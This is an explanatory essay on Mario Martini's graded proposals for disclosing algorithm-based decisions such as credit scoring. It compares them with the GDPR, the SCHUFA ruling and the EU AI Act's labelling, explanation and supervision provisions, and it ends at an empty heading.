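# Mario Martini on algorithmic transparency, explanation and trade secrets

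## What problem is disclosure meant to solve, and how does Martini grade it?

Mario Martini is a German professor of public law who writes on how the state should regulate algorithms. Since 2017 he has argued for graded disclosure of algorithm-based decisions, which are decisions that software makes alone or prepares for a human. He argues that the people affected should learn that an algorithm is in use and why it produced its result, while source code and training data should be open to supervisors and courts but not to the public. In a typical case, a bank refuses a loan because of a computed credit score. The bank is the operator of the system, and the applicant is the affected person.

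Martini wrote his main texts on the subject while he held a chair at the German University of Administrative Sciences in Speyer. In July 2018 he joined the Data Ethics Commission, an expert panel advising the federal government, according to *Prof. Dr. Mario Martini*, a profile from the German research institute CAIS. He left Speyer in June 2024 and is now professor of law and digitalization in Munich, according to the University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *Prof. Mario Martini*.

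Martini makes his argument in three texts. *Algorithmen als Herausforderung für die Rechtsordnung* (2017), or "Algorithms as a challenge to the legal order", is an article in the law journal JuristenZeitung. It summarises interim findings from a project on controlling algorithms in the Internet of Things, which the federal ministry of justice and consumer protection funded. In its first note Martini announced a monograph, which Springer published as the 400-page *Blackbox Algorithmus* (2019). The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv, then commissioned an expert opinion, *Grundlinien eines Kontrollsystems für algorithmenbasierte Entscheidungsprozesse* (2019), or "Outlines of a control system for algorithm-based decision processes". Martini built large parts of it directly from the article and the book, so agreement among the three texts shows only that his views are consistent.

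Disclosure is one part of Martini's programme, which his English chapter *Regulating Algorithms* (2020) divides into four steps: preventive rules, risk management while a system runs, legal protection after the event, and a code of conduct for operators. Most of the duties to inform people are preventive rules.

### Why algorithm-based decisions are opaque

Martini describes algorithm-based decision-making as partly a "black box", a term he credits to the American lawyer Frank Pasquale. In the opinion, he gives a technical cause and a legal one. A conventional program follows steps that a programmer wrote down, whereas a learning system, such as a deep neural network, derives its patterns from training data and can go on adjusting them, so an outsider can hardly reconstruct how it arrived at a result. The legal cause is that trade secret protection regularly prevents outsiders from looking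 at the code of proprietary software, even when something has gone wrong.

These causes call for different remedies. A legislature can order a company to disclose its code, which would deal with secrecy. The technical problem would largely remain, because a statute cannot make a neural network understandable.

Martini's own reason for expecting little from publication is more practical. Even with open-source software, whose code anyone may read, Martini observes that few people have the skill to examine the code thoroughly, and that each application adds its own configurations to the published parts. The average consumer still depends on an intermediary to check it. This is a good argument against relying on individual readers, but a weaker one against publication, because journalists, researchers and consumer associations could serve as the intermediary if the code were open to them. To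 justify keeping code from the public, Martini also has to rely on the operator's interest in secrecy.

When a decision is opaque, the person affected mainly loses the chance to object. Only someone who knows and understands the data, the sequence of steps and the weight of each criterion can check whether the decision was lawful. In the article, Martini connects this with discrimination. Profiling software draws conclusions about one person from probabilities about a group, and it finds correlations, not causes. Teenagers eat a lot of chocolate and often have acne, but it does not follow that chocolate causes acne. In one of his examples, someone living in the Berlin district of Neukölln must expect worse credit terms than an equally solvent person in Charlottenburg. Without some disclosure, the person in Neukölln cannot tell that the address made the difference.

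Martini doubts that people could protect themselves by being more careful about which services they use and what they agree to. He gives two reasons: the technology is too complex for most users to understand, and people who say they value their privacy often do not act on it, a gap that researchers call the privacy paradox. He cites an experiment with 3,000 students whose guiding question was "Pizza over privacy?". Reading pages of consent forms takes time, while the service is useful now, so in case of doubt people choose convenience. Martini concludes that the law should treat data protection partly as a collective good, with the state examining consent terms and systems on everyone's behalf.

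People who skip consent forms may also skip notices about algorithms, which is a difficulty for Martini's own proposals. Part of the answer is that the notice only has to reach people who have been refused something and want to contest the refusal, since they cannot begin without knowing that an algorithm was involved. Martini leaves routine checking to public authorities.

### What the GDPR already requires

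Martini starts with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are wide and include consent and decisions necessary for a contract, but operators who use them must take measures to protect the affected person's interests.

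Martini reads Article 22 as covering only decisions the computer makes "entirely on its own". A decision still counts if a clerk merely signs off the computer's result, but not if a human makes a real contribution to it. In the article, Martini also placed credit scoring as such outside the provision, because a score only prepares the lender's decision. He took this view in 2017, before the Court of Justice of the European Union had ruled on the point.

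Articles 13 to 15 deal with information:

- Articles 13 and 14 oblige the operator to tell people, without being asked, that automated decision-making takes place. They also call for meaningful information about the logic involved, the significance of the processing and its intended effects.
- Article 15 gives people a right to the same information on request, and to a copy of their personal data.

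The copy lets people check whether the data used in a decision were correct, complete and up to date. In Martini's view, it does not give them full access to the results. For example, the right of access does not readily extend to a profiling tool's classification of someone as "emotionally stable" or "conservative".

Martini sees the more serious gap in the duties to disclose automated decision-making and its logic. These duties refer back to Article 22 and so have the same limits. If software sorts the applications and a human then makes the choice, the operator does not have to provide this information. Martini calls this a noticeable regulatory gap, and most of his transparency proposals aim to close it.

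The recitals that open an EU regulation set out the legislature's reasons, but only the articles that follow can create binding duties. Recital 71 of the GDPR mentions a right to an explanation of a decision "reached after such assessment", but the articles contain no matching phrase. Martini therefore denied in 2019 that the GDPR imposed a general duty to give reasons for individual decisions. He also read the recital narrowly. He argued that the "assessment" is the one that follows when affected people have put their own point of view, so the recital concerns an answer to their objections, not an explanation for everyone.

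Germany cannot add the missing duties on its own, because the GDPR is meant to settle the matter for the whole Union and lets member states depart from the information rights only to restrict them. Martini therefore addresses his transparency proposals mainly to the EU legislature and drafts an additional clause for Articles 13 and 14.

### Grading by fundamental-rights sensitivity

Wider duties cost money, and Martini does not want them to fall on every operator. He rejects what he calls the lawnmower method, which would treat all software alike. The obvious ways of drawing a line do not satisfy him either. Martini goes through them in turn:

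- **Number of employees.** The GDPR uses a threshold of 250 for one of its record-keeping duties, but a firm's headcount reveals nothing about how sensitive its data processing is.
- **Turnover.** Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy at the centre of a scandal over Facebook data, did not need billions in revenue to threaten the privacy of a great many people.
- **Number of people affected.** Millions use a calculator app without danger to their rights, while 80 robots transporting chemicals might do considerable harm.

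Martini's preferred measure is fundamental-rights sensitivity, meaning how seriously a system can affect people's basic rights. He reasons from constitutional law, under which the state must protect these rights but operators also have rights, including property and the freedom to pursue an occupation. The more an application intrudes on a person's basic rights, the more the state can justify restricting the operator's.

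Health data and other specially protected categories raise the sensitivity, as do effects on rights beyond data protection, such as life, equal treatment or freedom of expression. Martini gives particular weight to exclusion from important areas of life when people have no alternative. A bad rating from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, can make it very hard or impossible to open a bank account or rent a flat. Recruitment software that dominates a sector of the labour market would have similar power over applicants.

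He combines these factors using a familiar formula, in which risk is the probability of harm multiplied by its severity. An authority could assign a value to each and compare the result with thresholds set by the legislature. But Martini supplies no scale, and he insists that the assessment must include value judgements. The formula helps to order the discussion, but two officials using it could still reach different answers.

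The procedure starts with a list of applications so harmless that they need no additional control. Everything else goes through two steps.

In Martini's scheme, a public body first estimates the risk of a typical application, such as scoring, and rates its sensitivity as high, considerable or low. The operator can then lower this rating through safeguards. Martini lists anonymising or pseudonymising large parts of the processing, using synthetic instead of personal data, strong encryption, and avoiding specially protected data. Voluntary transparency also counts, for example publishing anonymised comparison groups or checking the data for discrimination more often than the law requires. The operator must show that the safeguards justify the lower rating, and the supervisory authority must confirm it. Operators who rate themselves too low, deliberately or through gross negligence, should face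 penalties.

The sensitivity level determines the duties. At high sensitivity, the legislature could require an external audit or certification, continuing technical access for supervisors, and reasons for individual decisions. At low sensitivity, it could drop the duties to publish a full impact assessment, keep logs, and give supervisors technical access.

The two steps fit together only loosely. Anonymised data and strong encryption reduce the danger that information leaks or is misused, but they do much less to prevent a system from treating a person unfairly. A rejected applicant loses the same job whether or not the employer has published its comparison groups. Martini's reward for safeguards gives operators a sensible incentive, but it lets good conduct in one respect offset a different kind of risk, and he does not specify by how much. His labels are also inconsistent, because the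 safeguards are supposed to lower sensitivity from "high" to "normal", which is not one of his three levels.

### From recommendations to recruitment

At the end of the opinion Martini applies the scheme to eleven kinds of application and fifteen regulatory instruments. Five of the instruments bear on disclosure and advance checking. A labelling duty requires the operator to tell people that an algorithm is in use. Logic information is a general account, given in advance, of how the system decides and with what consequences. The explanation duty concerns the reasons for one particular decision, after the operator has made it. An impact assessment is the operator's own examination of the risks, and prior approval means that an authority must admit the system before anyone uses it. For four of the applications, Martini's ratings appear to be these:

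| Application | Labelling | Logic information | Explanation | Impact assessment | Prior approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment recommendations | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Individual pricing | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Applicant selection | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Facial recognition | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

Under Martini's proposal, a company that uses software to choose among job applicants would have to disclose that it does so, describe in general how the software works, assess its effects and give rejected applicants reasons. It would not need an authority's permission first. A streaming service that suggests films would also have to disclose its use of software and describe in general how it works, but it would not have to explain why it recommended one film over another. The hiring company has more duties because a wrongful rejection may deprive someone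 of a livelihood, which is a much greater harm than an evening wasted on a poor film.

Facial recognition appears to need prior approval, the most intrusive of the five instruments, but no explanation, so a more sensitive system does not always carry every duty that a less sensitive one does. A plausible reason is that an applicant receives a decision and may want to contest it, whereas a camera system can intrude on thousands of passers-by without addressing a decision to any of them. If so, an operator needs to know the kind of harm a system threatens as well as its severity, and a single scale of high, considerable and low cannot convey both.

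Martini describes the table's ratings as provisional, since they may change with an application's design, its spread and the way an operator uses it. He offers them more as a method than as a finished classification. The entry for entertainment recommendations shows why he needs this caveat. It groups Netflix suggestions with the Facebook home page, which would hardly belong in the same column if it were classed by its effect on public opinion. Two years earlier, in the article, Martini had cited Facebook's rumoured role in the US election campaign as a sign that algorithms could serve covert political influence, and elsewhere in the opinion he names software that shapes public opinion as a candidate for stricter rules.

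## What should a person affected by an algorithm be told?

Three of the duties in Martini's scheme inform the affected person directly: the label, the information about the algorithm's logic, and the explanation. EU law has since adopted parts of the scheme, mostly for systems it classes as high-risk.

### Labels and logic information

In the 2017 article, Martini calls a duty to label algorithm-based decisions the first component of transparency. It would cover all such decisions in sensitive fields, including those in which the software only assists a human. His examples in the opinion are a bank that lends on the basis of a score and a social network that sorts its users into personality types. He thinks the case for labelling is even stronger when people never chose to deal with the software. In 2018, for instance, Austria was planning to use scoring software in deciding which unemployed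 people would get help finding work.

Martini points out that financial law already has a similar rule, which requires trading firms to mark orders that come from algorithms. The special rules for algorithmic trading apply even when the software leaves a human some limited further work on the order. This shows that a legislature can regulate software that assists people, even if it doesn't fully automate the task. It is weaker evidence that labels help consumers, because the main users of these markings are exchanges and supervisors, who know what to do with them.

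Martini wants consumers to be shown symbols they can grasp at a glance. Otherwise, he fears, the duty to inform will only add another unread paragraph to the privacy notice. The GDPR lets operators choose whether to use standard icons, but Martini would make them compulsory. He also suggests a traffic-light scale for fundamental-rights sensitivity, modelled on energy labels and restaurant hygiene ratings.

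Martini records a mixed response to the idea. In a 2018 study of algorithmic decision-making, Schweighofer, Sorge and colleagues supported a wider duty but criticised how the label's content would be decided. The traffic light shows how hard it is to decide this. Martini's colours would indicate how seriously a type of system can affect people, whereas an energy label lets a buyer compare two refrigerators. Most credit-scoring systems would presumably start with the same colour, whether they were accurate or not. An applicant would know from the colour that the matter was serious but could not use it to choose between banks.

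Martini wants the duty to provide information about an algorithm's logic to apply as widely as the duty to label its use. He drafts an extra item for the lists of required information in Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR. Operators of software that is sensitive to fundamental rights would have to tell the affected person that an algorithm-based evaluation is taking place. They would also have to give meaningful information about the logic involved, and about the scope and intended effects of the processing for that person.

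Most of this wording is already in the GDPR. The main change is that sensitivity, instead of full automation, would trigger the duty to inform. Martini concedes that "sensitivity" would need a legal definition and more detailed rules below the level of the regulation. The GDPR requires information about the logic involved "at least in those cases", a phrase Martini has read in different ways. In 2017 he thought it left room for further applications that the legislature had not named. In 2019 he considered two narrower readings, one covering only profiling and the other all fully automated decisions. His draft would remove this ambiguity by omitting the phrase, but it keeps "meaningful information" without defining it, so operators could still argue about how much they have to reveal.

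### Reasons for a refused loan

Information about an algorithm's logic is general, but a rejected applicant wants to know why the software produced this result in her case. Martini proposes a duty to explain this to her, whether the software decides alone or assists a human.

In the article, Martini compares the explanation to the leaflet in a packet of medicine. His "digital package leaflet" would set out in simple terms how a result came about, and ideally the program would generate it automatically. It would contain:

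- the comparison groups the software used,
- its parameters,
- the principles that guided the decision in the individual case, and
- in general, the personal data that went into the decision, so that the person can check them.

Martini models the explanation on section 39 of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, which requires authorities to state the main factual and legal grounds for their written decisions. He argues that the explanation should be more detailed when the risk of discrimination and the threat to the person's privacy and autonomy are greater.

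Suppose a bank refuses a loan because of a low score. The applicant might learn from such a leaflet that the software had compared her with people of similar income who had recently moved house, and that an unpaid telephone bill and her address had counted against her. If she did pay the bill, she can have the entry corrected and apply again. If her address made the difference, she has reason to ask whether the bank is discriminating. She doesn't need the source code for either step, and Martini would not require the bank to give it to her.

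Martini does not specify whether the "parameters" in the leaflet must include the weight of each criterion, though he argues elsewhere that nobody can check a decision without knowing the weights. A list of twenty factors without them would be of little use to the applicant, because she could not tell whether the telephone bill had led to the refusal or had hardly mattered.

The explanation also must not expose trade secrets or the personal data of other people, such as members of the comparison group. The bank can usually protect those members' data by describing the group in general terms. Explaining the outcome is harder when a clerk makes the final decision. The leaflet can explain the score, but the clerk may have refused the loan for another reason, and Martini does not specify how the operator should explain the clerk's part in the decision.

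### Why should a private company owe reasons?

Section 39 binds the state, and in the opinion Martini calls extending it to private companies a paradigm shift. Parties to a private contract do not normally have to reveal their motives, however complicated. Even the General Equal Treatment Act, Germany's main anti-discrimination statute, does not strictly require private parties to give reasons. Martini wants to keep this freedom both online and offline, so he needs a justification specific to algorithms for making companies explain their decisions.

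Martini argues that algorithms err differently from people, sometimes in surprising ways, because they rely on correlations and not on causes. When a decision carries this risk of error and seriously affects someone's basic rights, he considers a duty to give reasons appropriate, above all if the decision has legal effect.

Martini's argument is only partly convincing. People also judge individuals by their group, and a loan officer who distrusts applicants from Neukölln makes much the same mistake as the software. A lender wants to predict who will repay, and a correlation can predict this well even if nobody knows the reason for it. The argument also applies poorly to conventional software, such as a program that rejects everyone below a fixed income. That program makes no hidden statistical inference, so Martini's reasoning gives little reason to require an explanation, even though its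 decisions are the easiest to explain.

Martini would impose the duty to explain where the risk of a false inference "is realised". Taken literally, this is circular, because the affected person often needs the explanation to find out whether an error has occurred. The duty works only if the legislature decides in advance which types of application carry the risk.

The scale of automated decisions is a better argument for requiring operators to give reasons. A prejudiced loan officer affects the customers of one branch, while a widely used score can hurt an applicant at one bank after another. The operator also has, or could keep, a record of the data and the model's output, which is easier to produce than an honest account of a clerk's motives. Martini already counts exclusion and the lack of alternatives when he grades systems by sensitivity. But if exclusion is the main reason for the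 duty, a dominant company whose staff reject applicants without using software should arguably give reasons too, and Martini does not want to extend the duty to such cases.

### Can the software supply the true reasons?

A duty to give reasons is of little use if the operator does not know them. Martini acknowledged in 2017 that even the creators of a neural network can often say only that it reached a decision, not why. But he argued that something that seems technically difficult is not necessarily impossible in the legal sense, and pointed to early attempts to trace a network's output back through its layers. In 2019 he still described the task as extraordinarily demanding.

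The reply is legally sound, because a legislature can require reasons and leave the operator to choose a model whose decisions it can explain. With a simple scorecard, which adds or subtracts points for each factor, the bank can read the reasons from the calculation. If it prefers a neural network for a sensitive decision, it can bear the consequences of being unable to explain the result.

An explanation that is readable but wrong is a harder problem. Developers can attach a second program that estimates which inputs influenced a network's result, but its account may not match how the network reached that result. An applicant who reads that her income was too low may find this plausible even if her address was the deciding factor. She would then contest the wrong point, and the bank might not notice the error either. Martini suggests generating the leaflet automatically, which would reduce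 its cost but would not correct such errors.

The bank, or a supervisor with access to the system, can partly check the explanation by changing the address, leaving everything else as it was, and running the application again. The applicant usually cannot do this herself. Martini's duty to explain therefore needs a standard of accuracy, but he sets only a standard of depth.

### Should people be able to challenge an inference?

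An accurate explanation may reveal that the software has drawn a dubious conclusion. In an example from the opinion, a website takes a slow mouse pointer as a sign of a dissatisfied customer, when the user is just tired or has a slow computer. Existing law gives the user little help. Martini reads the GDPR's right to rectification as covering the input data but not the resulting profile. The right to erasure can cover the profile, but erasing it helps only if the operator has not yet based a decision on it.

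In 2019 Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a right to reasonable inferences. As Martini describes it, people could contest inferences that are unverifiable or especially prone to error. To make this possible, the provider would have to explain why it needs the data for the inference and why the inference matters for the decision. It would also have to show that its methods of collecting data and drawing conclusions are reliable.

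Martini agrees that the law should address the conclusions as well as the data, but he rejects an individual right that people could enforce in court. German law protects a person's right to present herself to others, but gives her no right to be seen in a particular way. She can make someone stop repeating a damaging opinion, but she can't force them to retract it. Martini adds that the right would conflict with the operator's interest in secrecy and its freedom to decide. He prefers legal standards for the models themselves, with a supervisory authority checking whether their assumptions are valid, because the authority has the necessary expertise.

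The comparison with opinions is the weak part of this argument. A 20% risk of default is a forecast, not an opinion like "unpleasant", and anyone with the data can check it against how many comparable borrowers defaulted. Martini's own solution depends on such checks. Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal, at least as he reports it, would also require less than he assumes in his objection. A company would have to show that its method is relevant and reliable, but it could still reach an unfavourable conclusion about the person.

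Martini's case for supervisors is stronger, because one rejected borrower cannot tell from her own file whether a model is reliable across 100,000 people. But in the mouse example, the model may be right about most slow users and wrong about this one, and only she knows that her computer is old. She needs a way to tell the operator, even if the authority remains responsible for testing the model. Martini goes too far in treating such a discussion as only of limited use.

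### What EU law now requires

In December 2023, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected Martini's view that a credit score is mere preparation for a decision. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) summarise the ruling in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for the Austrian government. When a credit agency automatically calculates the probability that someone will meet future payments, the calculation is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a third party relies on it decisively in entering into, carrying out or ending a contract.

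The ruling narrows the gap Martini criticised. The duties to disclose automated decision-making and its logic apply where Article 22 does, so they now cover an agency whose score determines the outcome, even if a bank clerk signs the refusal. They still don't cover a score that is only one consideration among several. The ruling also contradicts a premise of another argument he made. In 2017 he held that Germany's provision on scoring violated EU law, partly because he thought scoring was not a decision and so could not fall under Article 22's exception for national legislation. His conclusion may still be right, but it needs other grounds. His view that the GDPR contains no general explanation duty must also be weighed against a 2025 judgment, C-203/22.

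The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, comes closer to Martini's proposals. Under Article 26(11), operators of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III must inform people when such a system makes or assists in decisions about them. The list includes systems used in recruitment, university admissions, credit scoring and access to public benefits. This duty to inform is essentially the labelling duty Martini proposed for software that assists in decisions, without the compulsory symbols. The article does not require operators to describe the system's logic.

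Article 86 also entitles a person to a clear explanation from the operator of what part the AI system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were. This applies only if the operator based the decision on the output of a system in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure, the decision has legal or similarly serious effects, and the person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Because the article covers the decision as well as the system's role, it deals with a clerk's own reasons better than the package leaflet does. But it does not list comparison groups, parameters or input data, and the person has to ask for the explanation.

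Wendehorst and Dorffner think the SCHUFA ruling removed much of the need for Article 86. They still read Article 86 more widely than Article 22, as covering any use that is by its nature likely to influence the outcome substantially. The recital is narrower, referring to decisions based predominantly on the system's output. Wendehorst has a stake in the matter because the opinion traces Article 86 at least indirectly to wording she had proposed earlier, and she edits a commentary on the AI Act with Martini.

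The two duties depend on each other, because people who do not know that a system was used are unlikely to ask about it. Wendehorst and Dorffner suggest that if someone only suspects it, objective indications, such as the frequent use of AI in the sector, should oblige the operator to say something about how it reached its decision.

The AI Act covers fewer applications than Martini would. Its list of high-risk systems includes pricing for life and health insurance but not individual pricing in general, for which he proposed all three kinds of information. A listed system can also drop out of the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does only preparatory work. The provider makes this assessment itself, as Kowalski (2026) notes in *AI Act*. However, the European Commission's draft guidelines state that human involvement does not change a system's high-risk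 status, which matches Martini's concern about software that assists human decision-makers.

Article 50, by contrast, requires disclosure of chatbots, emotion recognition, biometric categorisation, deepfakes and certain AI-generated texts. Providers must also mark synthetic content so that machines can detect it. A bank's chatbot must therefore be recognisable as a machine, but Article 50 does not require the bank to mention the software that scores the customer.

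In July 2026 the EU postponed most of the high-risk rules, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains. The position in December 2026 is as follows:

| Provision | What the affected person can learn | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13–15 | That a fully automated decision takes place, and its logic | 25 May 2018 |
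| AI Act, Article 50 | That a chatbot, emotion recognition or certain synthetic content is involved | 2 August 2026, with a transition to 2 December 2026 for marking by some older systems |
| AI Act, Article 26(11) | That a high-risk system makes or assists a decision about them | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 on its wording, but in practice uncertain |

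It is unclear whether Article 86 gives people any usable rights before December 2027, because the legislature postponed only part of the AI Act. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* delays the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the classification of high-risk systems and the notice duty in Article 26(11). Article 86 is in another chapter, so it applies from the general date of 2 August 2026. But it gives rights only against operators of high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that until then there is no high-risk system to explain. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III and that the legislature chose not to postpone it. Even if she is right, the bank has no duty under Article 26(11) to tell her about the system before December 2027. For now,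 her most secure claim to information is under the GDPR, provided that the score was decisive.

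## What should the public see, and what should only supervisors see?

The label and the explanation each give one person information about one decision. They can't show whether a scoring system treats thousands of applicants fairly, because that requires examining the whole system. Martini would give only supervisors access to such systems, and the public would get reports about them.

### What Martini would publish

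The main public document would be an impact assessment. The GDPR already requires operators to carry one out before risky data processing. As Martini reads Article 35, they only have to examine the consequences for the protection of personal data. A danger to someone's property or health may trigger the assessment, but the assessment need not cover it, and the operator need not publish the result. Martini wants operators of sensitive systems to assess all the risks before they bring the software to market, and then to publish their findings. A public register would collect the assessments, leaving out legitimate secrets. He points to similar registers for the risk analyses companies prepare when seeking approval for a medicine.

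He also drafts a GDPR clause that would require operators of sensitive software to publish the main contents and results of each assessment on their website. Martini considered limiting this duty to cases in which the operator must consult the supervisory authority anyway, which would spare small firms some paperwork. He decided against it because people should be able to learn about a service's risks before it leads its market.

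In the article, Martini argues that published assessments let people decide for themselves whether to accept an application's risks. But he himself doubts that anyone reads consent forms, and a loan applicant seldom chooses the bank's software. A journalist or a consumer association could make better use of the assessment, for example by comparing the bank's account with its customers' complaints. The bank, however, writes the assessment and has an interest in making it look good, so someone with access to the system has to be able to check it.

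Martini's proposed code of conduct uses such checks. Operators would declare on their websites each year whether they follow the code, and explain any departures from it. Martini would let the authority fine operators for false declarations.

Martini asks for more openness from news aggregators, services such as Google News or Facebook's news feed that use an algorithm to collect and rank articles. Aggregators above a critical size would have to give the public insight into the technical procedure they use to select and rank news. They would also have to disclose conflicts of interest, such as business ties that give them a reason to push certain sources down the list. He justifies these duties by the aggregators' influence on public opinion. He rejects a duty to carry particular content or a balanced range of views, because people use aggregators to get a selection that suits their preferences.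 In 2017 he wanted to add the disclosure duty to Germany's interstate broadcasting treaty, but by 2019 he thought the EU would have to legislate.

He leaves open how detailed this insight must be, and a company can publish a lot without revealing much. Krafft and Zweig (2019) point out in *Transparenz und Nachvollziehbarkeit algorithmenbasierter Entscheidungsprozesse* that Google has released more than 150 pages on how its human raters judge search results, but hardly anything about the learning method behind the ranking. The vzbv published their expert opinion on transparency a few months before Martini's.

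### Why not publish the source code?

Martini opposes a general duty to publish source code. He thinks it would go too far, given the trade secrets at stake, and would not help with some systems. A neural network's source code sets up the network and the training procedure, but it doesn't specify or show the patterns the network uses to make decisions. Those patterns are in the numerical weights that the network learns from data. Two banks could use the same code, train it on data from different customers, and get different scores for the same applicant.

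This technical argument does not apply to a simple scorecard, where the formula is the decision pattern. An applicant who could read the formula would learn a lot, and the only remaining reason to withhold it is the operator's interest in secrecy. For neural networks, Martini's point means that an examiner needs the trained model and the data more than the code, but even there it does not justify secrecy in general.

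Krafft and Zweig give an example of how little publication can achieve by itself. In 2017 France released the software that calculates its taxes, with more than 17,000 variables and about 1,000 functions. The code was written in "m", a language developed for the purpose, and came without the compiler needed to run it. Krafft and Zweig conclude that disclosure does not necessarily bring insight unless the code is also required to be understandable. But they also report that participants in a hackathon, a collaborative programming event, then wrote the missing compiler. A group of determined programmers could therefore use code that was useless to the average taxpayer, which supports the earlier objection that experts could read code on the public's behalf.

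### What supervisors should be able to examine

According to Martini, supervisors can usually reach a reliable judgement only if they see the learning mechanisms, the underlying data, the results and, where necessary, the source code. His model for the powers this requires is Article 58 of the GDPR, which already lets data protection authorities demand information and investigate operators.

Krafft and Zweig's opinion uses a medical case to show why the data matter. The Canadian start-up Winterlight Labs developed software to detect signs of Alzheimer's and other diseases in speech. The company trained the software on native English speakers with a particular dialect, and it learned to associate short pauses with illness. The software then wrongly flagged people who paused because they were less familiar with English. A supervisor could have read every line of the program without finding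 this error, but a list of the people in the training data would have given a strong hint.

Martini wants these checks to continue while the system is in use, because updates and further learning can change its behaviour. If a court rules against a discriminatory decision two years later, the version of the system that made it may no longer be in use.

One tool for continuing supervision is the control algorithm, software that searches another system's decisions for anomalies. It uses much the same statistical methods as that system to work out which factors carry the most weight. In Martini's example, an employer's software learns to rate staff as "outstanding" partly by the hours they work, which indirectly disadvantages women because they work part-time far more often. A control algorithm could detect the gap in ratings without access to the code, but it could not determine whether the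 employer had a legally sufficient reason for counting hours. It would also need data on each employee's sex. The need for such data is a serious obstacle when checking for discrimination by ethnic origin, which employers and banks often do not record.

Past decisions also show only the cases that happened to arise. Martini therefore wants operators to provide a test interface that lets supervisors examine, at any time, the version of the system in use. His main example is credit scoring, where people who suspect that a score disadvantages some group can hardly prove it from outside. The OpenSCHUFA campaign tried to do so by collecting donated credit data, but soon reached its limits because the data were too few and not diverse enough.

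Data donation had worked better for search engines. In 2017 more than 4,000 people donated their Google results for a set of queries, and researchers including Krafft and Zweig found little or no personalisation. Everyone could send Google the same query, so differences between the results were easy to interpret. Two SCHUFA customers, however, differ in income, debts, address and much else. A supervisor with a test interface can change one of these and hold the rest constant, which an outsider cannot do.

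Logs would preserve evidence of what the system did at the time of a disputed decision. The GDPR's record of processing activities covers only basic facts, such as the purpose of the processing and the categories of people affected. In 2017 Martini called for extensive logs of program runs and, where appropriate, learning steps, but he conceded that these could be extremely expensive for highly networked or learning systems.

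The opinion offers a less demanding alternative for systems that are not highly sensitive. The operator could choose how much to log, but would bear the risk of logging too little. If a claimant presented signs of unlawful processing, the operator would have to use its logs to prove that the system had complied with the law at the decisive moment. If it could not, it would lose on that point. This is a sensible incentive, because only the operator can create the evidence. But it helps only claimants who already have such signs. Martini suggests that they could rely on test findings, so the reversed burden of proof works best where supervisors carry out tests.

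Martini proposed wider access in 2019 than in the article, but what he added was mainly a standing means of testing. In a footnote to the article, he wrote that supervisors or courts might need to see the code on reasoned suspicion or through an in camera procedure, which keeps secret material from the other party. The article also proposed an "algorithm TÜV", named after Germany's vehicle inspectors, which would examine the code of conventional programs before their use in especially sensitive fields. The interface he proposed in 2019 would be permanent and require no suspicion, but it would give access only to the running system, so a supervisor could submit test cases and read the scores without seeing any code. For the code itself, he still spoke of access "when needed".

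### Should consumer associations run their own tests?

Martini decides against opening the interface to consumer associations and arbitration bodies. Thorough tests could reveal a company's most valuable secrets and, in extreme cases, slow or destabilize the system. A single suspicious result may also be a "phantom" rather than a real error, and there are no common standards yet for conducting tests.

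Instead, Martini would let authorised associations compel the authority to run a test. He compares this with the German procedure for forcing a public prosecutor to bring charges. The association would have to present signs of an unlawful practice and show that it could not properly use its right to sue without the test.

Three of Martini's four reasons against direct access are weak. Limiting the number of queries would protect the system's stability, as he suggests in a footnote. Misleading results and missing standards are problems for an authority's tests too, and good standards would help both kinds of tester. The fourth reason, secrecy, is serious because someone who can submit enough invented applicants may be able to reconstruct the scoring formula from the answers.

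Krafft and Zweig are more open to outside testers. They sort systems into five classes by how much harm wrong decisions could cause and how easily people can get a second assessment. Operators of systems in all but the lowest class would have to offer an interface for outside testing. Supervisors would see training data and code only in a higher class, which includes software that decides who receives which election advertisement. Krafft and Zweig think consumer organisations and specialised NGOs could take part in the checks, but they would let workshops with the parties involved decide who gets access to the interfaces. Their opinion therefore doesn't settle whether an association should have the same access as an authority.

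The best argument for independent testers is that an authority may lack the staff or the curiosity to look into a problem. Martini makes a similar point in a footnote, warning that the law should not reduce public insight too far because researchers, associations and the "IT community" also need to be able to check systems. His proposed right to compel an official test would preserve part of their role, but an association would first have to present signs of illegality, and that threshold may be too high. OpenSCHUFA failed because outsiders could not collect enough evidence, and an association in the same position would struggle to meet the threshold. A plausible pattern of complaints should be enough. Martini also does not specify how much of the result the association would see, although it could hardly decide whether to sue without it.

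### One algorithm authority or many supervisors?

In Germany, the competition authority, the state media authorities, the financial supervisor BaFin, the anti-discrimination agency and the data protection authorities all deal with algorithms. Martini rejects the idea of replacing this arrangement with a single authority, though he sees the appeal of concentrating scarce technical skills. The work would still require expertise in several areas of law. BaFin, for example, may have the broadest experience with algorithms, but its task is to protect trading systems, not privacy. A single authority would also face constitutional obstacles, because the German states generally carry out federal laws and EU law guarantees independent data protection authorities.

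Martini prefers a federal support unit, modelled partly on the Federal Office for Information Security. It would develop standards and send teams of testers to help the existing authorities, which would keep their legal powers. Germany could create it without a change to the GDPR. The proposal fits the problem well, since data protection officers and banking supervisors may need the same statistical expertise. But it does not specify which authority acts first when a credit score raises questions of data protection, discrimination and financial supervision at once.

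Krafft and Zweig also favour a specialised agency, which would deal mainly with the transparency duties and carry out some of the checks. But they reject an algorithm TÜV, because nobody can evaluate such software apart from its social setting. In their example, an airline's software seats families apart. This annoys the families, and a study found that it can also slow an evacuation, because separated family members may move towards each other in an emergency. An inspector who examined only the seating software would probably miss this danger.

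### What the AI Act opens to supervisors and the public

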